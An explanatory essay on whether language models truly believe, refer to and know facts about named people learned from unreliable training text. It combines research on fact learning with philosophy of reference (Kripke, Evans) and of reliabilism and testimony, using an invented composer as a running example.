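# Whether language models hold reliable beliefs about entities learned from unreliable sources

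## What it means for a model to believe something about a named thing

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a large body of writing, which is the source of most of what it can report about people, places, companies and diseases. That writing varies in reliability, and includes encyclopedias and court records as well as gossip, advertising copy and pages that nobody checked. Whether a model believes or knows a fact it learned from an unreliable page is partly a philosophical question, but it can also partly be studied by experiment, because researchers can choose what a model is trained on and then test how it behaves.

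Helene Marwitz, a minor composer invented for this example, was born in Görlitz. The only page in a model's training text that mentions her birthplace is on a fan site whose owner copies carelessly. About half of the birthplaces on the site are wrong, but hers happens to be right. A user asks the trained model where Marwitz was born, and it answers Görlitz.

The answer is correct, but three questions remain open. The first is whether the name in the model's output refers to Marwitz. On the causal theory of names, a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to its bearer, so an unreliable page may connect the name to her as well as a reliable one. The second is whether the model believes that she came from Görlitz or only outputs a likely word. The third is whether, if it does believe this, it formed the belief in a way that usually yields truth. The answers can differ, since if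 the site's owner had typed Graz, the model might still refer to Marwitz but believe something false about her.

### What next-token training rewards

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that did follow and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, its weights, so that the same token would get a slightly higher probability next time. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Averaged over the training text, it is the cross-entropy,

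L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

where p is the distribution of the training text and p̂ is the model's approximation to it.

Suppose a training page contains the sentence "Helene Marwitz was born in Görlitz", and the model gives Görlitz, treated here as one token, a probability of 1 in 100 at that point. The loss on that token is about 4.6. Once training has raised the probability to one half, the loss is about 0.7. The arithmetic would be the same if the page had Graz instead, because the loss doesn't depend on where Marwitz was actually born.

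*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists the result among the causes of model error, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Large bodies of training text contain many factual errors, and a model may repeat them after its first stage of training. The paper's main theorems show that such a model would make errors even if every training sentence were true. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, minus some correction terms that are normally small. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, we should expect wrong answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. The share of facts that occur once matters because it indicates how many facts the text leaves out altogether. The bound therefore implies that models get many facts of the kind recorded about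 Marwitz wrong, but not that a model will get Marwitz herself wrong.

A model trained this way may still track truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) objects to inferring how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Representing what is true could similarly help a model predict text. That seems right in general, but it gives little reason to trust what a model believes about Marwitz's birthplace. A birthplace can't be worked out from other facts, and the model's only evidence is one sentence and whatever the rest of the page shows about how careful its owner was.

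### How a fact gets into the weights

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models only on synthetic biographies. The standard run had 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and current city. For each biography, a program picked a person, chose one of 20 stock sentences for each attribute, and shuffled the order. The researchers kept five more sentences per attribute out of that person's training text to test the model on wordings it had never seen for that person. They count success on this test as knowledge, and reproducing a particular training sentence as only memorization.

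Very early in training, the model learned general statistics, such as which cities appear as birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible from those statistics alone, without knowing anything about any individual. The model started to associate particular cities with particular names only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

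During the plateau, the model's attention mechanism, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, was developing the pathway from the person's name to the slot where the city belongs. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns borrowed from a model that had passed this point, the plateau disappeared. The facts themselves seem to be stored in the model's feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table with the name as the key.

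When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau got shorter, apparently because the model could build its recall mechanism on the frequent names and then use it for the rest. However, its recall of the rare people suffered. In a run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else, and the finished model was reliably right about the celebrities but right only about half the time about the others. Shuffling the order of the sentences was crucial to learning, and the models also needed some variety in phrasing, so repeating an identical biography helps less than restating it in different words.

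In the standard run each person came up about 32 times (16,000 training steps of 128 biographies, spread over 64,000 people), whereas Marwitz came up once. Earlier work by Chang and colleagues, which Zucchet and colleagues discuss, found that each encounter with a fact raises its probability a little and that the gain fades if the fact is not repeated. One careless page may therefore have almost no lasting effect on a model, so the example has to assume that it had enough. The experiment measures how models learn facts about people who do not exist, and they would presumably learn a false biography of a real person the same way.

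A confident answer about an entity does not show that the model has learned anything about it. As soon as the models began to answer correctly about people in their training text, they also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who weren't in it, though they were less confident about these people than about the familiar ones.

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when asked. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) further trained three models of roughly three to four billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions and answers about half of them, then tested the models on the other half. Models that got the biographies first and the questions afterwards scored over 38 percentage points lower than models that got both mixed together, although both groups had stored the biographies.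 In the mixed group, a statement and a question about the same person mostly produced similar internal states, which let the question retrieve the stored fact. In the other group, the two mostly produced dissimilar states.

### Weights, prompts and stages of training

Stored knowledge here means what a model can use from its weights without having the source text in its prompt. If a user pasted the fan page into the prompt and asked about Marwitz, the model could answer correctly even if its weights held nothing about her. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish the weights, which are lasting, from the activations, which are temporary internal states that a model computes while it processes a particular text. Information from a prompt is held in the activations, so the model no longer has it when the next conversation starts.

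Text can affect a model's weights at several stages of training. Pretraining is the first, long phase of training on general text. Continued pretraining extends it, often with newer or more specialized text. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses data developers chose for a particular purpose. For chat models, it usually includes a phase in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

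How well a model learns and retains facts about people depends partly on when it is trained on them. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a fully trained model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in restored only part of the lost performance. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the model's earlier training data went much better: accuracy on the 120,000 non-celebrities rose from 50% to nearly 70%. They also trained models on one group of people after another, which is closer to continued pretraining. New groups became easier to learn as training went on, but the models forgot earlier groups faster than they learned new ones.

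Kalai and colleagues note that later training also reduces some errors inherited from the training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But people rating answers are unlikely to look up Marwitz. Kalai and colleagues also point out that most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers compete on, give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better than abstaining, which is another reason not to infer belief from a confident tone.

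### Two ways of crediting a model with belief

Philosophers offer two main ways of deciding whether a model believes something. One looks at its pattern of behavior. Schwitzgebel (2022) defends this approach in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*. On his view, you believe there is beer in the fridge if you are disposed to go there when you want one, to say yes when asked, and to be surprised if the shelf is empty, whatever goes on inside you. The other looks for an internal state that functions as a belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes this view, the believer must have a representation with the right content that is ready for use in inference and in deciding what to do. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend the internal approach for language models, whose behavior is limited but whose every internal number researchers can read and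 alter, and they set out standards for what counts as a belief.

The two accounts can disagree about Marwitz. Suppose the model answers Görlitz when asked directly where she comes from, but leaves her out when a user asks for composers from Görlitz, and accepts a user's claim that she is a native of Graz who grew up there. For Schwitzgebel this is an in-between case, as when someone half remembers a name, and there need be no further fact about whether the model "really" believes she comes from Görlitz. Someone who looks for a stored representation will want a yes or a no, which is awkward to give for models like the ones Zhang and colleagues trained in two stages, because they store a fact but fail to recall it in response to most questions.

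Some evidence suggests that the behavioral route works for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. They used 16 different prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models they were much less accurate. But the prompts always included the relevant details of the case. The result therefore shows that a strong model can act consistently on one estimate of an uncertain matter, but not that it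 has a stable stored opinion about something like a composer's birthplace.

Finding a representation inside a model does not by itself show belief, because imagining also involves representations, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out. A belief, unlike something imagined, is correct only if it is true. A model that learned to continue fan pages might represent Görlitz as what such a page would contain next, without treating that answer as true. Telling the two apart would require testing whether the representation also guides answers unrelated to fan pages.

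### Reliably formed and firmly held

A belief is reliably formed if the way it was learned mostly produces true beliefs. Reliabilists in epistemology use this test to decide whether a belief is justified. A belief is firmly held if the model applies it across tasks and keeps it when challenged, whether or not it is true. Frank Ramsey already separated the two in 1931, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. He counted a belief as knowledge if it was true, certain and obtained by a reliable process, so he treated certainty and reliability as separate conditions.

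The model's belief about Marwitz's birthplace, as first described, is true but has neither property. Beliefs taken from this site are true only about half the time, and after a single reading the belief is probably not firm.

With a better source, the belief could be reliably formed and still weak. If the model had read the birthplace once, in a digitized parish register with almost no errors, it would have learned it in a reliable way. But a single reading might affect the model so little that it drops the answer when a user replies that the birthplace was surely Graz.

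In the reverse case, the site's owner types Graz by mistake, and four hundred other sites repeat the claim in their own words. The model then meets the name often and in varied phrasing, the conditions under which the models of Zucchet and colleagues learned best. It may well list Marwitz among Austrian composers, explain her style by her Styrian childhood, and keep answering Graz when a user corrects it. The training loss counts each of the four hundred copies, even though they all derive from one person's typing error.

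## Names learned from mistaken informants: Gödel, Peano and Madagascar

A model that learned from four hundred websites that Helene Marwitz was born in Graz has a false belief about her only if its word "Marwitz" refers to her. Long before language models existed, philosophers asked how people can use a name to refer to someone when most of what they have heard about that person is untrue.

### The description theory and its counterexamples

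According to the description theory, a name refers to whoever fits what the speaker associates with it. In the older version, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, each name goes with one description, so "Aristotle" might stand for the man who taught Alexander the Great. John Searle and others replaced the single description with a cluster, which allows Aristotle to fail some of the descriptions and still be Aristotle. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, broke the cluster version down into theses. Apart from one about necessity, they amount to this:

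1. Each name goes with a family of properties, namely those the speaker believes its bearer to have.
2. The speaker believes that some of these properties, alone or together, pick out exactly one individual.
3. If one individual has most of the properties, with the important ones counting for more, the name refers to that individual.
4. If no single individual wins this vote, the name refers to nothing.
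5. The speaker knows without investigation that the bearer, if there is one, has most of the properties.

If this were right, unreliable sources would threaten reference itself, because every false statement about Marwitz would make the name more likely to refer to someone else or to nobody.

Kripke's best-known counterexample concerns the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved the incompleteness theorem. Many people have heard nothing else about him. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Schmidt is then the only person who fits the description. By thesis 3, people who say "Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem" are referring to Schmidt, and what they say is true. Kripke thinks this is clearly wrong, because they are talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

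The argument depends on readers sharing that judgment, and not everyone seems to. Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in this story to refer to Schmidt. Stanley (2008) discusses their challenge in *What Kripke Should have Said*, but points out that the Gödel case was only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory.

Kripke took another example from the history of mathematics rather than inventing it. Many people think of Giuseppe Peano as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that carry his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that readers ignored. If the description theory were true, these people would have been talking about Dedekind whenever they used the name "Peano". It seems much more natural to say that they are wrong about Peano.

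A speaker's beliefs may also fit nobody. Kripke varies the Gödel story so that the proof appeared on a sheet of paper through a random scattering of atoms and contains an unnoticed error. Everything the speaker believes about Gödel could then be false, yet the name would still refer to him, contrary to thesis 4. Thesis 2 fails in more ordinary cases. Someone who can only say that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" has no description that picks him out, but can still use his name to refer to him.

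One could try to save the theory by changing the description to "the man most people credit with the theorem". Kripke objects that most people might by now credit Dedekind with the axioms, in which case a speaker with outdated information would refer to Dedekind by "Peano". He also objects that the description is circular if everyone relies on it, because people can't credit Gödel with anything until something else has made "Gödel" refer to him.

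### The chain from speaker to speaker

Kripke's alternative begins with a baptism. Parents name a baby, or an astronomer points at a star and names it. Others learn the name from them and pass it on, until it reaches people who have never met the bearer. A description can also fix the reference at the start. For example, Leverrier may have named Neptune as the planet disturbing the orbits of others, before anyone had seen it. Experimenters do something similar when they train a model on a sentence that introduces a made-up alias for a famous person. Kamp (2022) restates the theory in *The links of causal chains* and notes that people can pick up a name by reading it as well as by hearing it.

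A name's reference depends on the actual chain of speakers who passed it on, and a speaker may be wrong about that chain. In one of Kripke's examples, a man learned the name "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. When the man uses the name, he still refers to the orator. Language models usually can't report which page a fact came from, but on this account that doesn't stop them from referring to the right entity.

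But a causal connection isn't enough. Kripke adds that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and give his name to your pet aardvark, your use of the name is causally linked to the emperor but doesn't refer to him. Kripke also compares two bad teachers. One tells a class that Newton's great discovery was that something pulls things to the earth, and the pupils acquire a false belief about Newton. The other tells a class that "George Smith" squared the circle, using whatever name comes to mind, which happens to be his neighbor's. Kripke doubts that these pupils have acquired a belief about the neighbor. A fan site that copies carelessly resembles the first teacher, and a site that fills its pages with invented people under ordinary names resembles the second.

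### Madagascar and the dominant source

The philosopher Gareth Evans agreed with Kripke that reference has a causal component, but in 1973 he gave a counterexample to the simple chain account. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, believing that he was following local usage. *Proper name change* (1998) explains the problem. Polo's use was connected by a chain to people who used the name for the mainland, so his use referred to the mainland. Our use is connected to his, so ours should refer to the mainland too, but it obviously doesn't.

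Evans proposed that a speaker usually uses a name to mean the dominant source of the information they associate with it. The dominant source is the thing that causally produced the most important part of that information. This differs from the description theory because a source need not fit what people believe about it. Gödel is the source of most people's information about "Gödel", even if that information is fraudulent, whereas Schmidt has no connection to it. The island eventually became the source of nearly everything that Europeans associated with "Madagascar", so the name came to refer to the island.

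Sainsbury (2025) finds a tension in Evans's views. Evans thought it was easy to acquire a name and use it to refer to its bearer, but much harder to think about that bearer. If he was right about both, a model's word could refer to Marwitz even though the model had no belief about her.

Kripke responds in an addendum to *Naming and Necessity* that we use names to communicate with other speakers, so we normally intend to keep the reference we received. Once people widely use "Madagascar" with the present intention of referring to the island, that intention overrides the name's distant link to the mainland. He admits that this needs work, including a way to distinguish intending to use a name for a certain object from merely believing that the object is the only one with some property. Without that distinction, believing that Gödel alone proved the theorem might be enough to make "Gödel" refer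 to Schmidt.

Devitt (1998), another defender of the causal theory, writes in *Historical–causal theories* that a name is "grounded" in its bearer many times after the original naming, whenever people use it while perceiving the bearer. Every sailor who landed on the island and called it Madagascar would have added such a link. Michaelson (2022) also defends a version of the theory designed to accommodate the case. A model trained only on text perceives nothing, so it can't add links of this kind and can at most take over those its sources already have.

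### Two people with one name

Polo himself may have had mixed information. According to a historical note hosted by the National Institute of Informatics, the distance he gives from Socotra proves that he meant the island, but his account probably combines descriptions of two places. Training text also combines descriptions of different people.

Suppose there was a second Helene Marwitz, a botanist. A model's training text contains a hundred statements that use the name, 70 from material about the composer and 30 from material about the botanist. Assume that the model associates all hundred with the name, that they carry equal weight, and that none is true of both women. The trained model outputs "Helene Marwitz wrote two string quartets and catalogued alpine mosses."

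On the description theory, the answer depends on how many of the statements are true. If all of them are, the composer has 70 of the 100 properties, so the name refers to her and the model has made a false claim about her and mosses. If only half the statements about each woman are true, the composer has 35 properties and the botanist 15. Neither has most of them, so by thesis 4 the name refers to nobody. We could relax the rule so that the name refers to whoever has the most properties. But if 40% of the composer's statements are true and all of the botanist's are, the composer has 28 properties and the botanist 30, so the name would refer to the botanist only because the composer's fans were careless.

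Evans's account avoids this result because it depends on where the statements came from, not on whether they are true. The composer is the source of 70 statements, so she is probably the dominant source, which would make the claim about mosses a false claim about her. But Evans didn't think dominance depended only on the number of statements. If the 70 were all concert listings from one season and the other 30 covered the botanist's whole life, the botanist might be dominant instead. With a more even split, there might be no dominant source.

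For the causal chain theory, the proportions don't matter. There were two baptisms, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke thinks that in a technical sense each such act creates a separate name, even if the two sound alike. *Semantics and the Ambiguity of Proper Names* looks to the causes of a particular use of "John" to explain why it designates one John rather than another. The claim about quartets leads back to the composer and the claim about mosses to the botanist, so each would be true of the right woman. But the model's sentence contains the name only once, and all hundred statements changed the same weights. If the model guesses a date of death that appears in none of its sources, there may be no fact about which woman's death it has dated.

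Researchers could check whether the model represents the two women separately. Coenen and colleagues found that BERT, an earlier language model, represents an ambiguous word differently depending on its sense, so that its uses form separate clusters. If uses of "Helene Marwitz" formed two clusters, it would make sense to treat the model as using two names. If they formed only one, Evans's account would seem to fit better, since the model would have a single body of mixed information. Zucchet and colleagues found that a name works like a lookup key, which suggests that models could easily merge namesakes. But every person in their experiment had a unique name, so the experiment doesn't show how often models do this.

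### Whether a model's words inherit reference

The discussion so far has assumed that a model's words can refer. In *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue against one popular reason for denying this. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same words. The ants' trail means nothing, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. To make a claim about Peano, Luke's word "Peano" must refer to him. Luke has never met Peano, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has read only a one-sentence article about him, which contains the same mistake. His word still refers to Peano, unlike the ants' pattern, because he got the name from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano.

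Suppose a model is trained on Luke's article and produces the same sentence. The usual objection is that a model only receives strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol can't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history, because people wrote them in order to refer to things. Luke's word gets its reference from such a history even though he knows nothing about it, so a model's ignorance of the history shouldn't matter either. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, and whether a model is connected to the history in the right way remains open. In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that a model might belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate in many cases.

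Their argument seems to answer the objection about form, but it does less to show that models meet Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to preserve a name's reference. They point out that children refer to things without reflecting on speech communities, so any required intention must be minimal and implicit, and they leave open whether models have even that. They also imagine Izzy, who is isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a text screen. Most people would say that Izzy's words refer, which is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy presumably has intentions like anyone else, so the example doesn't show that a system could refer without them.

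Ostertag's reply in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) centers on intention. In Kripke's account, each speaker joins the chain by intending to keep the reference they received. Anyone who leaves out intentions has to hold that a word's history fixes its reference by itself, a view Ostertag calls naive externalism. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but thinks their optimism depends on it.

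Ostertag's case against this view relies on a theory of explanation. To explain why one thing is so rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. For example, John's untreated syphilis helps explain why he developed paresis when two people without it did not. The history of the word "water" can also explain why it refers to H2O rather than XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks the same but that nobody on Earth has encountered. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word around water. Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, but finds that this doesn't help, since chemists themselves use "water" for different things in different contexts.

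People's names raise a similar problem. Everyone who met Marwitz also met her right hand, so causal contact alone can't explain why "Marwitz" names the whole woman rather than just her hand. But her parents could have settled that when they named her, and a model that learns the name much later would only have to inherit the result. The oxygen argument therefore shows that history alone doesn't create reference, but it doesn't rule out a model inheriting a reference that people have already established.

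The objection about intentions is harder to answer. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if, as Cappelen and Deutsch maintain, reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers. He doubts that either condition holds. Lederman and Mahowald, whose work Mandelkern and Linzen discuss, propose instead that models do not belong to our speech communities, but that their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

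Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object from an internalist position, on which meaning depends on what goes on in speakers' minds. They first point out that the argument covers only names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". It is unclear what object the history of the word "democracy" would lead back to, or what place a model's "here" would pick out. This objection limits the argument's scope but doesn't weaken it for names like "Marwitz".

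Their more basic objection is that only people refer, by using words with an intention. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks, and we treat them differently because we suspect that Luke meant something. They think a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out English sentences would clearly have no philosophical importance, even if it were as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. But Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, because the ant trails, unlike Wikipedia, have no history connecting them to Peano. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks fluency is enough for reference.

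Baggio and Murphy also recognize a problem with denying that a model's names refer. If "Peano" in a model's biography of him refers to nobody, we can't call the biography's mistaken claims false. They therefore suggest that a model's text can be about a subject, such as electrons, even though the model can't refer to it. If this also works for people, then "Marwitz was born in Graz" is about Marwitz, and we can check it against the records. Calling this connection aboutness instead of reference makes little difference to whether the answer is accurate.

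### When nobody bears the name

Some chains lead back to an invention. Suppose the owner of the fan site makes up a pupil for Marwitz, Anton Reuss, and other sites repeat the claim. Each new writer intends to refer to the same person as the previous writer, but that person never existed. Donnellan, in *Speaking of Nothing*, discusses Jacob Horn, whose existence was in doubt, and concludes that if Horn did not exist, no statement that ascribes a property to him is true. In negative free logic, which Sainsbury describes, every simple sentence containing a name without a bearer is false. "Reuss studied in Leipzig" and "Reuss exists" are then both false, so "Reuss does not exist" is true.

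Even if a real musician's life happened to match the invented one, the name "Reuss" would not refer to him. Kripke argues that finding a detective who had done everything Sherlock Holmes did would not show that Conan Doyle had been writing about him. There would also have to be a historical connection between the name and the person. Likewise, if doctors discovered a real condition with the symptoms of the invented disease bixonimania, the name would not refer to that condition without such a connection. A connection can develop over time, however. David Lewis observed that "Madagascar" could have become the island's name even if it had started out as the name of a mythical place. If enough writers used "Reuss" for a real musician, it could become his name. A name can also stop referring to a real person. "Santa Claus" can be traced back to a historical saint, but Kripke thinks that children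 who use the name today are probably not referring to him.

A model's success in learning about someone is no evidence that the person exists, as the invented people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment show.

In the example, Marwitz existed, and a careless fan site can still pass on her name. If a model's words can inherit reference at all, "Marwitz" refers to her whether the site gives her birthplace as Görlitz or Graz. So the fact that the name refers to her is no reason to believe either birthplace.

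## True information from an unreliable speaker: the creationist teacher and the consistent liar

If a language model learned from a careless fan site that Helene Marwitz was born in Görlitz, its belief may be true and about the right woman. Most philosophers would still hesitate to say the model knows where she was born, because the site gets about half its birthplaces wrong. Defending that hesitation requires an account of which ways of forming beliefs are good enough for knowledge, and a view about how far a learner's knowledge depends on its informant's.

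### Process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the process that formed it produces truths. He observed that we regard beliefs as justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which are mostly right, and as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization, which are often wrong. Goldman didn't require a process to be perfect, so on his theory a justified belief can be false. He left the required share of truths vague, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it must be more than half, and presumably well over half. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the simplest reliabilist theory of knowledge keeps Ramsey's conditions that a belief be true and come from a reliable process, but drops his condition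 that it be certain.

People don't have to be able to say what justifies their beliefs. They forget where they learned much of what they know, and Goldman holds that a belief whose source is forgotten stays justified if the original evidence was good and memory preserved the belief. So a model's inability to name the page where it learned a fact doesn't count against the justification for its belief.

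Goldman treated memory and reasoning separately because neither can be expected to turn falsehoods into truths. He called such a process conditionally reliable if its results are mostly true when its inputs are true. Training could count as conditionally reliable, since a model that absorbs its text faithfully would hold true beliefs if the text were true. But Goldman also required the input beliefs to be justified, and he thought a sound final step was not enough for knowledge if something earlier had gone wrong. By analogy, faithfully absorbing a careless page wouldn't be enough for knowledge either.

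### Which description of the process counts?

Goldman noticed a difficulty with his theory, and Conee and Feldman (1998) developed it into a major objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and these events belong to countless types. For example, Smith formed a belief by sight, classified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window glass). Some of these types are much more reliable than others, so the theory can't be applied to her belief until someone says which type matters.

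The problem is at least as serious for learning from text. Suppose that the rates of truth for birthplaces were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Description of the process | Share of resulting beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| Learning a birthplace from web text | 80% |
| Learning a birthplace from this fan site | 50% |
| Learning a birthplace that many sites repeat | 95% |
| Learning a birthplace that many sites copied from this fan site | 50% |

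The model's belief that Marwitz came from Görlitz fits the first two descriptions, which lead to different verdicts if the threshold is, say, 75%. In the version where the owner typed Graz and four hundred sites repeated it, all four descriptions fit. The false belief that Marwitz came from Graz looks very well justified if we describe it as a claim that many sites repeat, but not if we add that they all copied it from one carelessly written page.

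Very narrow descriptions don't help. Goldman pointed out that a type with only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. "Learning Marwitz's birthplace from this page" would be 100% reliable simply because the page happens to be right. Goldman suggested that the relevant types should be content-neutral, meaning that they can take inputs with any content. He wanted to exclude processes like believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, this process would be perfectly reliable, but we wouldn't consider the resulting beliefs justified. The restriction also seems to exclude "believing whatever this site asserts", which is unfortunate because we want to take the site's identity into account.

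Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general rule instead of picking a type case by case, it must give plausible verdicts, and it must not covertly bring in another theory, for example by making "belief based on adequate evidence" one of the types. They think the prospects of meeting all three are "worse than bleak".

Two of the replies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses give different results for models. Jack Lyons identifies the type with the information-processing algorithm that produced the belief and any variables that affect how it runs, such as lighting for vision. If a model absorbs a fan page and a parish register in the same way, the source isn't such a variable, and both beliefs come from one process with one rate of truth. If the model absorbs the register more strongly, they come from different processes. James Beebe also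 starts with the algorithm but divides its uses by anything that makes a statistical difference to truth. That would separate the fan page from the register even if the model couldn't tell them apart. Critics of Beebe object that this division may be able to continue until each class contains only truths or only falsehoods, which would reduce reliability to truth. Lyons's proposal seems more useful here, because researchers can test whether a source affects how a model learns.

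Other philosophers reply that every theory of justification faces some version of the problem. They may be right, but we can't tell from that which row of the table to use.

### Speakers who don't know what they say

Most of what a model learns is closer to testimony than to perception, because it consists of other people's statements. On a popular view, testimony transmits knowledge from speaker to hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* splits this view into two claims. One is that a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. The other is that if the speaker knows something, and the hearer believes it on the speaker's word and has no unanswered reason for doubt, the hearer comes to know it. Supporters compare testimony to memory, because I can't know something by remembering it if I didn't know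 it before.

Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is about Stella, a devout teacher who believes in creationism on faith. Stella recognizes that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution and thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her fourth-grade class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and seem to know it, although Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it herself.

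In Lackey's other case, a brain injury has made Bertha lie about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon then makes her misidentify the animals too, in a pattern that cancels out the lies. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but tells people she saw a deer. Almost everything she says about these animals is therefore true, even though almost all her beliefs about them are false. Lackey thinks that a neighbor who has good reason to trust Bertha can learn from her that there was a deer on the path.

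Lackey concludes that we learn from what people say, not from what they believe. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of her book, describes the issue as a choice between a "belief view" and a "statement view" of testimony. In another review of the book, also titled *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) agrees that hearers can learn from people who don't believe what they say, as long as the testimony itself is reliable and meets some further conditions.

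In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel examine several replies that defenders of the transmission view can make to the case of Stella. One is that she isn't testifying, just as a child who repeats a technician's router instructions over the phone without understanding them isn't testifying. But Stella understands what she says and endorses it as a teacher. Paul Faulkner makes a better reply. He accepts that Stella doesn't know, but points out that the biologists whose work she read do. On his version of the view, somebody earlier in the chain has to know, but not necessarily the last speaker.

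Carter and Nickel designed a counterexample to this version. Three physicists, all devout, have grants from a religious foundation and expect to show that a certain particle can't be observed. One of them observes it and submits a paper. The other two review the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. None of the three believes the result, because it conflicts with their faith. Stella then teaches it to an advanced class. Her pupils seem to know that the particle exists, although nobody before them did. Bertha's case raises a similar problem for Faulkner, since the chain starts with her and she thinks she saw a horse.

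Robert Audi argues that pupils who rely only on Stella's word don't know what she teaches them, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or not. If they also have reason to think that the school only allows true material, they may know it, but not purely through testimony. Carter and Nickel answer that their Stella chooses her own material, and that by Audi's standard hardly anything people learn in a classroom would count as testimonial knowledge. Sebastian Kletzl suggests instead that Stella is really telling the class that, according to the experts, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she does know. But pupils in a science lesson take away the claim about humans, and Stella knows this and doesn't qualify the claim.

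Tyler Burge now holds that knowledge can belong to the chain as a whole, even if no single person in it has everything that knowledge requires. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. People can learn from a scientific instrument that displays its readings in English, and nobody feels a need to say that the instrument knows anything. Burge thinks human testimony is different because its reliability comes from people's rational capacities and so isn't accidental. Bertha's operation makes her reports dependable from one day to the next, and it's hard to see what more her neighbor needs, even though someone who agrees with Burge could object that she is reliable only because of that strange operation.

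If Lackey is right, a speaker with unreliable beliefs can be a good source, and an expert who knows the truth but lies for money can be a bad one. A model trained on text gets only the speaker's statements, so a copywriter who believes in homeopathy but summarizes clinical trials accurately is a good source for it, while a knowledgeable collector who invents biographies to raise the price of a manuscript is a bad one. The owner of the Marwitz site is a bad source because of what he publishes there, whatever he privately believes.

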